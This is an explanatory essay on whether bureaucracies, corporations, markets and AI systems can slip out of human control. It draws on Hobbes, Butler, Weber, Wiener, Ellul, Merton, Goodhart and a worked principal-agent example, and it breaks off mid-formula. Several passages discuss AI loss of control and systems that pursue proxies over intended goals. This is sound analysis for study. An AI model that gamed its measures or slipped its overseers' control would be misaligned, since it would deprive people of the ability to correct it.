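# Can institutions outrun human control? Bureaucracies, corporations and machines as autonomous systems

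## What does it mean to say that an institution is out of human control?

An institution is out of human control, in the rough everyday sense, when people set it up for some purpose and later find they cannot steer it. Writers have made this complaint about states, ministries, companies and markets, and some now extend it to artificial intelligence (AI). Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, groups all of these together. A bureaucracy, a market and a computer each reduce the world to narrow inputs (entries on a form, prices, bits) and find patterns in them at a scale no single mind could manage. But "out of control" covers several different complaints, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

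### The basic terms

An institution is an organisation, or a standing set of rules, that coordinates many people and outlasts any of them. A hospital keeps its wards, rota and name after every doctor who worked there in 1990 has left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes such bodies as structures of roles, each with its own tasks and rules and filled by different people in turn.

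A bureaucracy is an organisation that works through written rules, files, fixed offices and a hierarchy. In a passport office, the clerk decides only what the rules assign to her desk and records her decision in a file, and an applicant can appeal to the office above. New Learning Online's *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* reprints the passage in which Weber, the German sociologist, described the files and the hierarchy. He found them in private business as well as in the state, so an insurer's claims department is a bureaucracy too.

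The historian Robert Hessen defines a corporation as a legal and contractual mechanism for running a business for profit, using capital that directors and officers manage on behalf of investors. A teacher whose pension fund owns shares in a supermarket chain is in a small way one of its owners, but has no say over what goes on the shelves.

A market is a looser institution, a standing set of rules under which people trade. In a large market, no single trader sets the prices. When frost kills part of the coffee crop, the price goes up and people drink less coffee, most of them without having heard of the frost. The economist Friedrich Hayek saw prices as running summaries of facts too complex for anyone to survey, and *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* draws on his point to class markets as technologies of information.

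Optimisation means repeatedly changing what is done in order to raise some measure. A shopkeeper who moves the chocolate every week and keeps whichever arrangement sells most is optimising. So are the engineers who train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* describes how information about the model's wrong predictions passes back through its layers of simple computing units, which are adjusted to bring the predictions closer to a rough optimum.

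An optimiser usually raises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, as exam marks do for learning. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Oliver Braganza of the University of Bonn explains why the two seldom match. Somebody has to collect the proxy with limited money and in time to settle a competition, so it leaves out whatever comes to light only later. For example, a university that hires a scientist on her publications would like to know whether her findings will hold up when others repeat the work, but nobody knows that when she is interviewed. Competition for the proxy can then widen the gap between it and what people want, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

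When one party works for another, economists call the one who wants the work done the principal and the one who does it the agent. For example, a couple selling their house are the principal, and their estate agent may have different aims because he or she earns nearly as much from a quick sale as from a good one. *The Essential Elements of Corporate Law* counts the same conflict, between managers and shareholders, among the main problems that company law has to address. Closer supervision only partly solves the problem. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that an agent with better skills or knowledge is useful only if the principal leaves her free to use them, and that this freedom also makes a difference in aims harmful.

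Alignment is the degree to which a system does what the people concerned want. For example, a bus company that runs its last bus after the late shift ends is in that respect better aligned with its passengers than one that stops running at six. The term is used mostly in writing about AI, but it applies equally well to institutions.

### Three complaints in one phrase

Someone who calls an institution uncontrollable may mean that it produces results nobody intended, or that nobody can stop or redirect it without unacceptable sacrifice. A stranger claim is that the institution pursues an end that none of its members holds. People easily shift between these meanings, so it helps to consider each separately.

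Imagine a town with an office that sells residents permits to park near the railway station. The office exists to give residents kerb space, and its staff sincerely want that. The permits work, but commuters start leaving their cars outside a primary school half a mile away, which nobody intended. The office is easy to correct, though, and when parents complain, the council redraws the zone at its next meeting.

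The same office could have a different past, in which its founders feared that a later council would sell the streets to developers and so made the permits perpetual rights that pass with each house. Forty years later, the town wants a tram line, but buying out several thousand householders would cost more than the line itself. Everything has gone as the founders planned, and the staff still believe in the scheme, but the town cannot redirect it at a price it is willing to pay.

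Or suppose that the founders wanted revenue and wrote a manual on how to sell as many parking permits as possible, including when to send reminders and whom to offer a discount. The founders are now gone. One of the present clerks is there for the pension, and another dislikes cars, but they follow the manual and sales rise every year. An outsider could predict the office's next move well by assuming that it aims to sell permits, although nobody inside cares about that. Yet the founders intended this result, and the council could still vote to close the office.

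This last case is more ordinary than it sounds. Many people do their jobs because they are paid to, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as an objection to the theory that members of an institution share its ends. Those who believe in group agents (organisations with aims of their own) and those who do not also disagree about whether the office's "aim" is then anything more than a convenient way of talking.

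Some of the complaints are also more serious than others. Unintended results occur wherever people act together, and by themselves they call for repair. Only the inability to repair them should be called a loss of control. A goal that no member holds matters mainly because it removes one source of correction. The staff of the revenue-driven office may never notice that anything needs correcting, since none of them was monitoring the goal.

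### Control by whom, and for whom

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a definition that makes this more exact. To be in control is to be able to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. Goals that would come about anyway do not count, so humanity does not control the sunrise. On their account control needs four things:

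- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- parts whose own goals fit the goals of the whole.

The sensing did not pick up the cars outside the school, and the parents supplied the missing information. The perpetual permits took away the council's ability to change a goal, and better information would not restore it.

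Control in this sense always depends on which level and which party we consider. A council that has lost its say over the station streets may still run the rest of the town well, and the householders with perpetual permits have lost nothing. A claim that an institution is out of "human control" therefore needs to specify which humans it means.

Some theorists would reject the question of whether institutions can escape human control. Watson and Brezovec, as discussed by Chin and colleagues, hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it, so control over politics was always a fantasy. If they are right, no institution has ever left human control, because none was ever under it. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who reliably gets what she wants by shaping the conditions a system responds to has control, if imperfectly. Their reply seems right, if only because the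 opposing view leaves no way to describe how a council that can redraw a parking zone differs from one that cannot.

Korinek and Balwit apply the question of "which humans" to AI. They call an AI system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. They call it socially aligned only when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between the two is due to externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who never agreed to them.

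Direct alignment can fail at several points. The operator may misjudge what he wants or fail to convey it, or the system may take the wrong actions even when the goal was conveyed well. In one example, a developer who wants to avoid racial bias removes race from the data used for a program that screens job applicants. The program picks up the same bias from names, addresses and schools, so direct alignment fails because the developer does not get what he wanted.

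Another example is harder to classify. A developer builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If he is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he set too narrow a goal. If he finds out and changes nothing, the software and the harm are the same, but the system is doing what its operator wants and the failure is social.

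Korinek and Balwit also count organisations and governments as agents, and the distinction applies easily to them. A chemical company that pays its shareholders well and pollutes a river is serving its operators. Calling it a runaway machine excuses its owners. It needs to be restrained by a law or a tax, the sort of remedy Korinek and Balwit propose for externalities. If a company's own directors cannot stop the pollution, a law or a tax will not be enough.

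Social alignment poses its own difficulty because a society rarely has a single set of wishes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method short of dictatorship turns individual rankings into a complete and rational social ranking. Korinek and Balwit settle for the choices on which people broadly agree, and they accept that the answer depends on the size of the group. For example, a firm's AI system that takes customers from a rival helps the firm and harms the rival, while most people in the country may be content to let the two compete.

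### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the case for worry about institutions and AI runs as follows.

1. People build a construct, such as a ministry or a company, to serve an end.
2. The construct works through rules and measures that only approximate the end.
3. People come to need the construct, and some of them defend it.
4. Attempts to correct it then fail, or come too late.
5. AI systems share these features, and have others that make matters worse.

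If all five hold, people should expect to lose control of AI systems much as they have lost control of institutions, and probably more thoroughly.

Charters, statutes and the minutes of founding meetings can help test the claim that an institution has drifted from its purpose. The claim is open to doubt, though, because many markets grew up without a founder to set their purpose. Some social theorists also hold that institutions serve mainly as instruments of power. If so, an institution that seems to have drifted from its stated purpose may be working as intended.

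To test whether rules and measures miss the goal, researchers need to measure the goal separately, before and after people are rewarded on the original measure. For schools, this might mean a second test with no consequences attached. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that whenever incentives or selection rely on an imperfect proxy, there is pressure to make the proxy worse, though the resulting failure is often only partial. The size of the gap between the measure and the goal therefore matters, and an anecdote about one absurd target doesn't show how large it is.

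Showing that people need an institution takes different evidence from showing that they defend it. We can judge how much users need an office by what they would lose if it shut for a month, while budgets, lobbying records and votes show who defends it. Neither need nor defence amounts to a loss of control. People need and defend hospitals for good reasons, and the same is true of almost any successful public service.

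The whole argument therefore depends on the claim that correction fails, which is also the hardest claim to test because reforms that failed loudly are easier to remember than ones that worked. A fair test would start from a list of attempted reforms, chosen without regard to how they ended, and record what each cost and how long it took. Danzig, unlike the pessimists, points out that failures in markets and bureaucracies have repeatedly brought in regulators, auditors, inspectors and judges, and he expects machines to follow a similar path. That record is evidence that correction happens, but it doesn't settle whether correction came early enough. Judging that requires specifying what damage would make a correction too late.

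Applying this argument to AI requires evidence from AI systems themselves, and a search for differences that could make AI either harder or easier to control than institutions. One reason for worry, according to Danzig, is that the means of controlling bureaucracies and markets developed alongside them over centuries, while machine intelligence will allow less time for reflection. Korinek and Balwit give a reason for hope, which is that it is easier to establish whether an algorithm's loan decisions are biased than it was when individual loan officers made them.

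### What the comparison with AI is for

Some authors use institutions to explain AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract. The designer and the drafter both have to translate their intentions into a structure that guides someone else's behaviour, and both lose something in the translation. Such a comparison is useful if it makes a problem clearer or supplies tools that economists and lawyers have already developed, even if the likeness goes no further.

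The analogy between institutions and AI has to meet a higher standard when it is used for prediction. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), which compares economic entities with machine-learning systems, distinguishes the positive analogy, roughly the features that two things are known to share, from the hypothetical analogy, a further feature that someone infers from them. Ministries and AI systems both work through proxies, which is part of the positive analogy. The claim that AI systems will resist correction because ministries have done so is hypothetical, and it holds only if whatever produced the resistance in ministries is also present in the machines. Ministries have staff with careers to protect, for instance, so a forecast about AI has to identify what plays the same part in AI systems.

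Other authors claim that institutions and AI systems now act together, which does not require the two to be alike. Danzig thinks the most immediate concerns about machine intelligence will be about how bureaucracies and markets use it. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes a company that has to keep both human and algorithmic agents working towards its objectives. The company would be responsible for what its clerks and programs do together, however different they are. Evidence for this claim would come from observing an office before and after software took over part of the clerks' work.

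## Where did the idea come from?

Writers compared institutions with machines for some three centuries before anyone built an electronic computer. They agreed that people can lose control of what they set up, but disagreed about why. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described a promise that nobody could take back. Later writers pointed to dependence, competition, expert knowledge or badly framed instructions. It matters who is right, because a law that fixes one of these problems may do nothing about another.

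### A promise nobody can take back

Hobbes reasoned in *Leviathan* (1651) that if life is only the motion of limbs, started by some inner part, then a watch has an artificial life and a state is an "artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one. Magistrates are its joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that make each joint do its duty. The state's business is the people's safety.

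Hobbes argued that people create the state out of fear. Without a common power over them they would fight, so each agrees with every other to transfer his right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, and to treat whatever that sovereign does as his own act. Hobbes called the state a "mortal god".

The bargain is hard to undo because the subjects make it with one another. The sovereign promises nothing, so he can never be in breach and no misrule sets them free. If some subjects claimed that he had broken his word and others denied it, no judge would stand above both sides, and they would be back to fighting. People who voted against the sovereign have to obey him too. A subject who complains of an injury by the sovereign is complaining of something he himself authorised. Even the sovereign's death does not free them, because the right of succession provides an "artificial eternity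 of life".

People therefore choose this loss of control, knowing its drawbacks. Hobbes considered the objection that subjects would be miserable under a ruler with unlimited power. He answered that the worst any government does to its people is scarcely noticeable compared with the horrors of a civil war. He also saw what economists now call the principal-agent problem. Whoever represents the people has family, friends and money of his own, and will mostly put them first. Hobbes preferred kings to assemblies partly because he thought a king cannot be rich while his subjects are poor.

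Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* concerns what subjects may rightly do, not what they are able to do. The English had beheaded their king two years before the book appeared. A later chapter releases subjects from their duty once the sovereign can no longer protect them. Subjects have lost control of the state to a king or an assembly, but the state is still under human control. The political theorist David Runciman has since taken up Hobbes's description of the state as an "artificial man" in writing about AI.

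### Dependence and competition

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who farmed sheep in the province. He had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about machines and evolution, records that he had already published an anonymous dialogue on Darwin's theory in the same newspaper.

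Butler's letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applies the theory of natural selection to clocks and steam engines. People keep and improve the machines that serve them, and this changes machines over time much as differences in survival and breeding change animals. Steam engines cannot breed, but engineers build new ones, fuel them and repair them. Butler expected people to become the weaker race, and machines to treat them about as well as people treat horses and dogs, since each side would still need the other. This could happen without any machine intending it. Each step suits the person who takes it, and together the steps lead to a population that spends its working life tending engines.

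Butler proposed destroying every machine immediately. He added that if this was impossible, our servitude to machines had already begun. That doesn't follow, because people can need something, such as hospitals, and still control it.

Nine years later, Butler gave a fuller version of the argument in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. One of the country's philosophers says that people would die out in six weeks without machines, so they can destroy only the machines they can spare. Even this is difficult, because those who use machinery wherever it is profitable seem to thrive best, and anyone who holds back loses ground to a neighbour who does not. The philosopher also doubts that people could ever safely rely on a machine's moral sense.

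The Erewhonians take his advice and, after a civil war, destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. The novel therefore contains both an argument that people are helplessly dependent on machines and an example of a society that gives them up. Butler also included a rival theory, which he recalled in a later preface had come from a second newspaper article. Another Erewhonian argues that machines are extra limbs, as a spade lengthens the digger's forearm. On that theory, people have no reason to fear machines as a rival race, because machines are extensions of their own bodies.

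Karl Marx, writing in London in the same period, was less interested in the machines than in their owners. His notebooks of 1857–58, the *Grundrisse*, define the aim of production under capital as wealth in general, meaning money that preserves and increases itself, with useful goods only a means to that end. A later part of the *Chapter on Capital* describes how profit goes back into production, so that each round starts from a larger sum and the circle becomes a spiral. *Capital Volume One* (1867) applies this to machinery. John Stuart Mill had doubted whether any invention had yet lightened anyone's daily work. Marx replied that owners install machines to make goods cheaper and to lengthen the part of the day in which workers produce for them without return, and never to lighten the work.

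Marx held that capital also has power over its owners, through competition. A manufacturer who stops expanding and making his goods cheaper will lose his business to one who continues, so he has to enlarge his capital just to keep it. Marx thought a miser hoards because of his temperament, but a capitalist does so because he is one of the wheels in a social mechanism.

The best evidence for this in *Capital* comes from manufacturers themselves. In 1863, twenty-six firms that owned potteries in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, asked the government for a law to limit children's work. They said they deplored the practice but could not end it by agreement among themselves, because no firm could afford to stop alone. Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts the following year. The case supports Marx on the cause, but it counts against the view that the compulsion is irresistible.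 Parliament could end what the owners could not because it had power over all the competing firms.

### Officials whom nobody can replace

Enforcing a law on child labour takes inspectors, who are officials. Max Weber wanted to know what happens once a country cannot manage without officials. In *Economy and Society*, which his widow published after he died in 1920, he argued that a fully developed bureaucracy is among the hardest social structures to destroy.

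A ruler needs the bureaucracy because its officials are experts who know more than he does, and they add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, but by Weber's account they failed because officials ignored them as the passing fancies of an amateur.

The public needs the bureaucracy because its work has to go on every day and no substitute exists. The work depends on long training, divided tasks and a habit of exactness. If force interrupts it, the result is chaos, and replacements hastily drawn from the public will struggle to master the work. Some of the knowledge they would lack is in the files, which record who owns what and how the office decided earlier cases. Some followers of the anarchist Bakunin hoped to abolish both property rights and domination by destroying these documents. Weber thought they had overlooked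 the habits of officials and citizens, who have learned to follow the accustomed rules and would go on doing so without the documents.

Yet the same bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who takes control at the top. An invading army can keep the officials of an occupied country at work by replacing a few of their chiefs. Bismarck spent decades making his ministers dependent on him, and was surprised when he left office to see them carry on as though one part of a machine had been replaced. On this account, the ruler and the ruled can no longer do without a bureaucracy, but they may still be able to direct the one they have. Later researchers have used counts to test whether public agencies outlast attempts to abolish them.

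Weber pointed out that being indispensable is not the same as having power, since slaves did indispensable work in slave-owning societies without ruling them. He left open whether the power of officials was growing everywhere. He thought their power came from knowledge their masters lacked, and in a 1918 essay he proposed, as a remedy, giving parliamentary committees the right to see the files, inspect offices in person and, if necessary, examine officials under oath. He also likened the bureaucracy to the machines in a factory, because he saw both as human intelligence in solid form. He feared that together they were building the housing in which future generations would have to live as bondsmen.

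### The wrong question

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) went further than Weber's comparison by giving a reason to expect offices and computers to fail in the same way. He was an American mathematician who had coined the term cybernetics for the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He used chess to introduce his argument about institutions.

A computer in Wiener's time could play chess by examining every possibility two moves ahead and choosing the move that led to the highest-scoring position. A better machine would learn from past games. Its designer would then have to separate the features that learning could never change, which Wiener called constraints, from preferences, which learning could change. If the designer forgot to make the rules of chess a constraint, the machine might turn without warning into one that did something else altogether.

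A Dominican friar named Dubarle, reviewing Wiener's earlier book *Cybernetics*, imagined a governing machine that would gather data on production, markets and opinion, and make the state the best-informed player in every game. Wiener thought the machine was far too crude to seize power. He feared that people would use it to control everyone else, and that leaders without a machine would govern by equally narrow methods. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing something similar. Neither had a single governing computer, but both had groups of men who applied a mechanical technique like parts of a machine.

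He thought the weakness lay with the people giving the orders. Americans prided themselves on know-how, he wrote, but were short of "know-what", the ability to settle what their purposes should be. He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano and was interested only in the mechanism, not the music. Such people accept a machine's decision without asking what principles lie behind it. A machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions to the letter, while one that can learn may reach decisions that its owners would not accept.

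Wiener put institutions in the same class as computers. In the 1954 revision of his text, he explained that he had not been speaking only of machines made of metal. When an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are flesh and blood. He named "bureaus and vast laboratories and armies and corporations" as machines in this sense. A person who hands a decision to one of them, like a person who hands it to a computer, will get the right answer only by asking the right question. On this argument, a corporation can fail without having a will of its own and without anyone inside it disobeying, because its members faithfully carry out an instruction that left something out.

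Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), explained the danger through stories about magic. In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water. The broom does exactly what he told it to do, but he cannot remember the words that will stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's tale *The Monkey's Paw*, a couple use a talisman to wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that their son has died in an accident, and offers them £200 in sympathy. They had not specified that the money must not come through their son's death. A machine that plays a war game will likewise pursue victory even if its own side perishes, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory.

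Wiener had an explanation for why people escape this fate every day. Most wishes come true in stages, so the person who made the wish can compare each stage with what she expected and turn back if it looks wrong. The danger rises when nobody can inspect the process until it is finished. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle to take over if it headed for a tree. Safety devices help only against dangers that somebody has already recognised. Earlier generations' vague or badly chosen aims did less harm because their tools were too weak to achieve them.

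In the same book, Wiener suggested one reason why people hand over decisions they could have kept. Some want to escape responsibility for a dangerous choice, so they place it on chance, on superiors whose policies they may not question, or on a device that nobody fully understands and everybody takes to be objective. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, blamed his superiors at his trial. Hierarchies and computers can both offer this escape from responsibility, so an official who has long blamed orders will find it easy to blame software.

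Wiener's comparison applies to an organisation only insofar as it uses its members as cogs. Real clerks often notice that a rule has produced an absurd result and telephone somebody, but noticing may not be enough. In Jacobs's story, the company's messenger breaks the news as gently as he can, but he still offers £200. His sympathy would have changed the outcome only if he, or someone he could reach, had had the authority to act on it before the accident. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison of AI design with drafting contracts rests on the same difficulty as Wiener's stories, and so, in part, does the novelist Charles Stross's description of corporations as "slow AI".

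### When the means decide the ends

Wiener assumed that people have purposes but express them badly. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul doubted that those purposes still decided much. His 1954 book, published in English as *The Technological Society*, is about what he called technique, by which he meant all the methods, in any field, that people have rationally developed for efficiency. A filing system or an advertising campaign is a technique just as a turbine is. Bureaucracy is therefore also a technique, so the theory covers both bureaucracies and machines.

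Ellul held that technique augments itself. Thousands of people each make some small improvement in their own work, without any plan for the whole. An improvement in one field then proves useful in others, and each brings problems that call for more technique. Cars, for example, created a need for traffic lights, and crowded junctions then created a need for engineers to time the lights. Ellul's two laws were that technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible, and that it grows geometrically, because the number of possible combinations rises faster than the number of techniques. He also held that nobody really chooses between methods, because the choice is automatic once one of them measurably gives a better result.

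The word "better" is ambiguous in this account. A farm can raise its output per worker or its output per hectare, and different machines suit the two aims. Somebody has to decide what to measure before methods can be compared for efficiency, and that person makes the choice that Ellul thought nobody makes. The claim of irreversibility is also doubtful. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and in 1978 its voters decided by a margin of about one percentage point never to switch it on. Ellul denied being a fatalist, and in his foreword to the American edition he wrote that the course of things might be changed by a general war, a growing number of people who understood the threat, or an intervention by God. These exceptions are so broad that it is hard to say what evidence would refute him.

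The American political theorist Langdon Winner reviewed this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and looked for mechanisms that someone could check. In one, which he called reverse adaptation, people build a system to serve an end and later adjust the end to suit what the system can do. A school that has bought equipment for marking multiple-choice tests may come to define learning as whatever such tests can measure, even if no one argued for that definition.

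In Winner's other mechanism, a large system needs predictable supplies, customers and rules to work well. To make them predictable, the people who run the system gain control of the markets in which they buy and sell, and influence over the politicians and agencies that are supposed to regulate them. They also look for a mission to match their equipment, encourage the needs they serve, or discover a crisis that only expansion can meet. By then the institutions that might have corrected the system depend on it or answer to it. Identifiable people with ordinary motives take every step, so Winner could explain a loss of control without attributing a will to machines.

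NASA, the American space agency, shows both the pattern and its limits. After the moon landing of 1969 it had rockets, launch sites and thousands of engineers, but no comparable task for them. Within months an official group that included NASA had proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle and a crewed flight to Mars. NASA was looking for a mission to fit the means it already had. But its attempt to control its conditions largely failed. President Nixon approved only the shuttle, and NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by 1975.

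Winner also suggested that people could find out how much they depend on a technical system by deliberately disconnecting it for a time. They would then see what they missed and what they had been doing only for the system's sake. He called this epistemological Luddism, meaning Luddism as a way of gaining knowledge. Unlike Butler's Erewhonians, who wrecked their machines to be rid of them, Winner wanted to learn whether people needed theirs.

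### Choice and momentum

Critics describe theories like Ellul's as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Jedlička makes the same criticism of some recent scenarios about AI. The sharpest reply came from sociologists who studied how particular inventions took shape. In a 1984 article, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker examined the bicycle. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled machine of the 1870s because riding it took nerve, while women and older riders saw it as dangerous. Inventors offered many designs, and none was best until these groups had settled what a bicycle was for.

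The air-filled tyre had a similar history. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until riders who used it began to win, and it then became accepted as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker, whose approach is known as the social construction of technology, treat the final design as the outcome of negotiation between groups and argue that it could have been different. The tyre is a documented case that supports the earlier objection about efficiency.

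Social constructionism explains why one invention takes different forms in different places, and why a design that engineers thought superior sometimes loses, both of which determinists find awkward. It is weaker on what happens afterwards. Once a city has grown up around the car, with suburbs and out-of-town shops, a resident who would rather not drive cannot undo the choices that shaped it. In a 1993 essay, Winner made the related complaint that researchers who study the groups that took part in a design tend to overlook the people who never had a say, and pay little attention to the technology's effects on people once it was in use. Determinists at least offer an explanation for why later choices are narrower than earlier ones, and why the capitalist and communist governments of the twentieth century built such similar factories and dams despite agreeing on so little.

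Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, tried to explain both findings by the age of the system. He argued that a young system is open to influence, while a mature one has what he called momentum. Its mass consists of plant, invested money and people whose skills fit nothing else, and their goals give it direction. His first case was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, the firm BASF learned to make ammonia by treating gases at very high pressure. After the war, its engineers used their equipment and expertise to make methanol and then to make petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported petrol. In 1933 I. G. Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed it a price and a market. Hughes thought that thirty years of commitment had made the offer very hard to refuse, though he did not think that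 the technology had forced the directors to sign.

A system with momentum can also change direction. Hughes's example was the American car industry, which resisted smaller and cleaner vehicles until the 1970s, when petrol prices rose, buyers switched to small imported cars, and Congress passed laws on pollution and fuel economy. Any one of these pressures alone might have achieved little. The manufacturers changed because all three affected different parts of the system in the same years.

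Hughes's account fits more of the cases than either of its rivals, but it can easily become a label that historians attach to whatever lasted. To predict anything with it, someone has to estimate a system's mass beforehand, for instance by adding up the investment that owners have not yet recovered and the jobs that would disappear. In 1978 Austria had one finished reactor, while France had a large construction programme under way and an industry to supply it. An observer who knew this could have guessed that Austria would find it easier to stop.

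## How can an organisation end up doing what nobody in it wants?

Momentum helps to explain why a large system is hard to stop, but not how an organisation comes to do something that its founders, managers and staff would all have rejected. Wiener thought this happened when people faithfully carried out an incomplete instruction. Social scientists have described two mechanisms in more detail. People may work towards a rule or measure that only stands in for the purpose, which can produce the bad outcome. An organisation may also divide a decision among so many people that none of them seems able to change the result, which makes the outcome hard to correct.

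### When the rule becomes the purpose

In 1927 Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot, declared that he intended to become an American citizen. The law required five years of continuous residence in the United States, and he spent part of that time in Antarctica, where he piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. He had sailed under the American flag, with an American expedition, to a base called Little America. The naturalisation bureau refused him citizenship papers because he had been out of the country. Its officials explained that they could not treat Little America as American soil, because that would mean ruling on an international question outside their authority.

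The American sociologist Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, used the case to illustrate goal displacement, in which a rule adopted as a means becomes an end. His argument, first published in 1940, was that a bureaucracy works only if its officials behave reliably, so their training must make them devoted to the rules. To be safe, it makes them more devoted than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than the expected load. The officials then come to value the rules for their own sake. When a case arises that the rule-makers did not foresee, the officials cannot adapt, and the habits that usually make the office efficient make it useless.

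Officials' terms of employment strengthen the habit. Promotion by seniority and a pension reward a career without irregularities, and colleagues who expect to spend their lives together tend to defend one another against the public and against elected superiors. Merton thought self-interest was too easy an explanation for all this. He gave more weight to pride in the craft, which he found even among pickpockets, who would run an extra risk for the prestige of a difficult theft. Applicants can do little about how officials behave, because only one office grants citizenship and they cannot go elsewhere as a shop's customers can.

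Merton had a plausible mechanism and some striking cases, but no count of how often offices go wrong this way. His best case is also less absurd than it looks, because a country has good reasons not to let naturalisation clerks decide who owns Antarctica. Balchen needed a clerk willing to send his case up to someone with the authority to make an exception.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

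Merton's officials are attached to their rules, but in 1975 the American management scholar Steven Kerr described a simpler route to the same result, which he called the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. He compared American soldiers in the Second World War, who could expect to go home once their side had won, with those in Vietnam, who went home at the end of a fixed tour, however the war was going. Commanders in both wars hoped their men would fight to win, but in Vietnam a soldier did best for himself by staying out of danger until his tour ended. Kerr's example shows that a rule can pull behaviour away from its purpose even when nobody is attached to the rule or approves of it, though the wars differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much the rule mattered.

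Kerr blamed managers' preference for objective measures and their habit of rewarding whatever they can see. His critics suspected that some of the folly was deliberate. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. For example, a police department may need its officers to do a lot of work that resembles social work, even if its official aims are different. If they are right, a mismatch between what an organisation rewards and what it claims to want is not by itself evidence that anything has gone wrong. Establishing that would require showing that rewarding the stated goal directly would have produced better results.

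Under Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. This happens because those who produce the data change what they do. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, formulated the law in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Economists had noticed that the amount of money in the economy moved together with spending and prices, and governments hoped to restrain prices by restraining money. But when the authorities put pressure on one measure of money, banks and their customers could move their business into forms of credit that it left out. The measure then no longer tracked what the authorities cared about.

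Soon afterwards, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made the graver claim that when officials base important decisions on a figure, they corrupt both the figure and the activity it measures. One of his examples was the share of reported crimes that a police force solves. Detectives who need to raise that share can offer leniency to a burglar who confesses to other break-ins. This makes justice worse, because the burglar with the most break-ins to confess gets the best bargain.

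To confirm Goodhart's law, a researcher has to show that the measure no longer tracks the goal. That isn't enough to confirm Campbell's law, which requires evidence that people are worse off. A service can improve even while the measure used to judge it becomes quite untrustworthy.

### A worker with two tasks

Economists worked out when a reward does harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, took up an American dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear speech. Earlier economic models could not represent this dispute because the worker in them had a single task and chose only how hard to work at it. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave her several tasks that compete for her attention, and assumed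 that her employer can measure some better than others.

To illustrate the model with small numbers, suppose a mechanic in a bicycle shop divides her time between repairing bicycles and checking that the repairs are safe. The owner can count the repairs but cannot tell how carefully she checks. Neither task is worth anything to him without the other, so let the value of her work be the hours of repair multiplied by the hours of checking. She gives the first 10 hours freely because she likes the work. If she works a total of *t* hours, where *t* is more than 10, the extra effort costs her ½(*t* − 10)², counted in money.

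On a flat wage, she works 10 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them. The owner asks for 5 and 5, the best division available, so the value is 5 × 5 = 25.

Now he adds a bonus of 2 for each hour of repairs. Both tasks tire her equally but only repairs earn the bonus, so she stops checking. She adds hours of repairs until the cost to her of working slightly longer reaches 2 per hour. At *t* hours that cost is *t* − 10, so she works 12 hours, all on repairs. The measured work has risen from 5 hours to 12, the owner has paid 24 in bonuses, and the value has fallen from 25 to 12 × 0 = 0.

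A smaller bonus would not help him. If it is *b* an hour, she works 10 + *b* hours, all on repairs, and the value is zero however small *b* is. This sudden drop depends on the assumption that she is indifferent between the tasks. A mechanic who would hate to send out a dangerous bicycle would give up only some of her checking.

Holmstrom and Milgrom have a more general formula that allows for this. Take the case in which the owner can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, and the worker still does some of each. The best bonus per hour on the measured task is then

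*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*,

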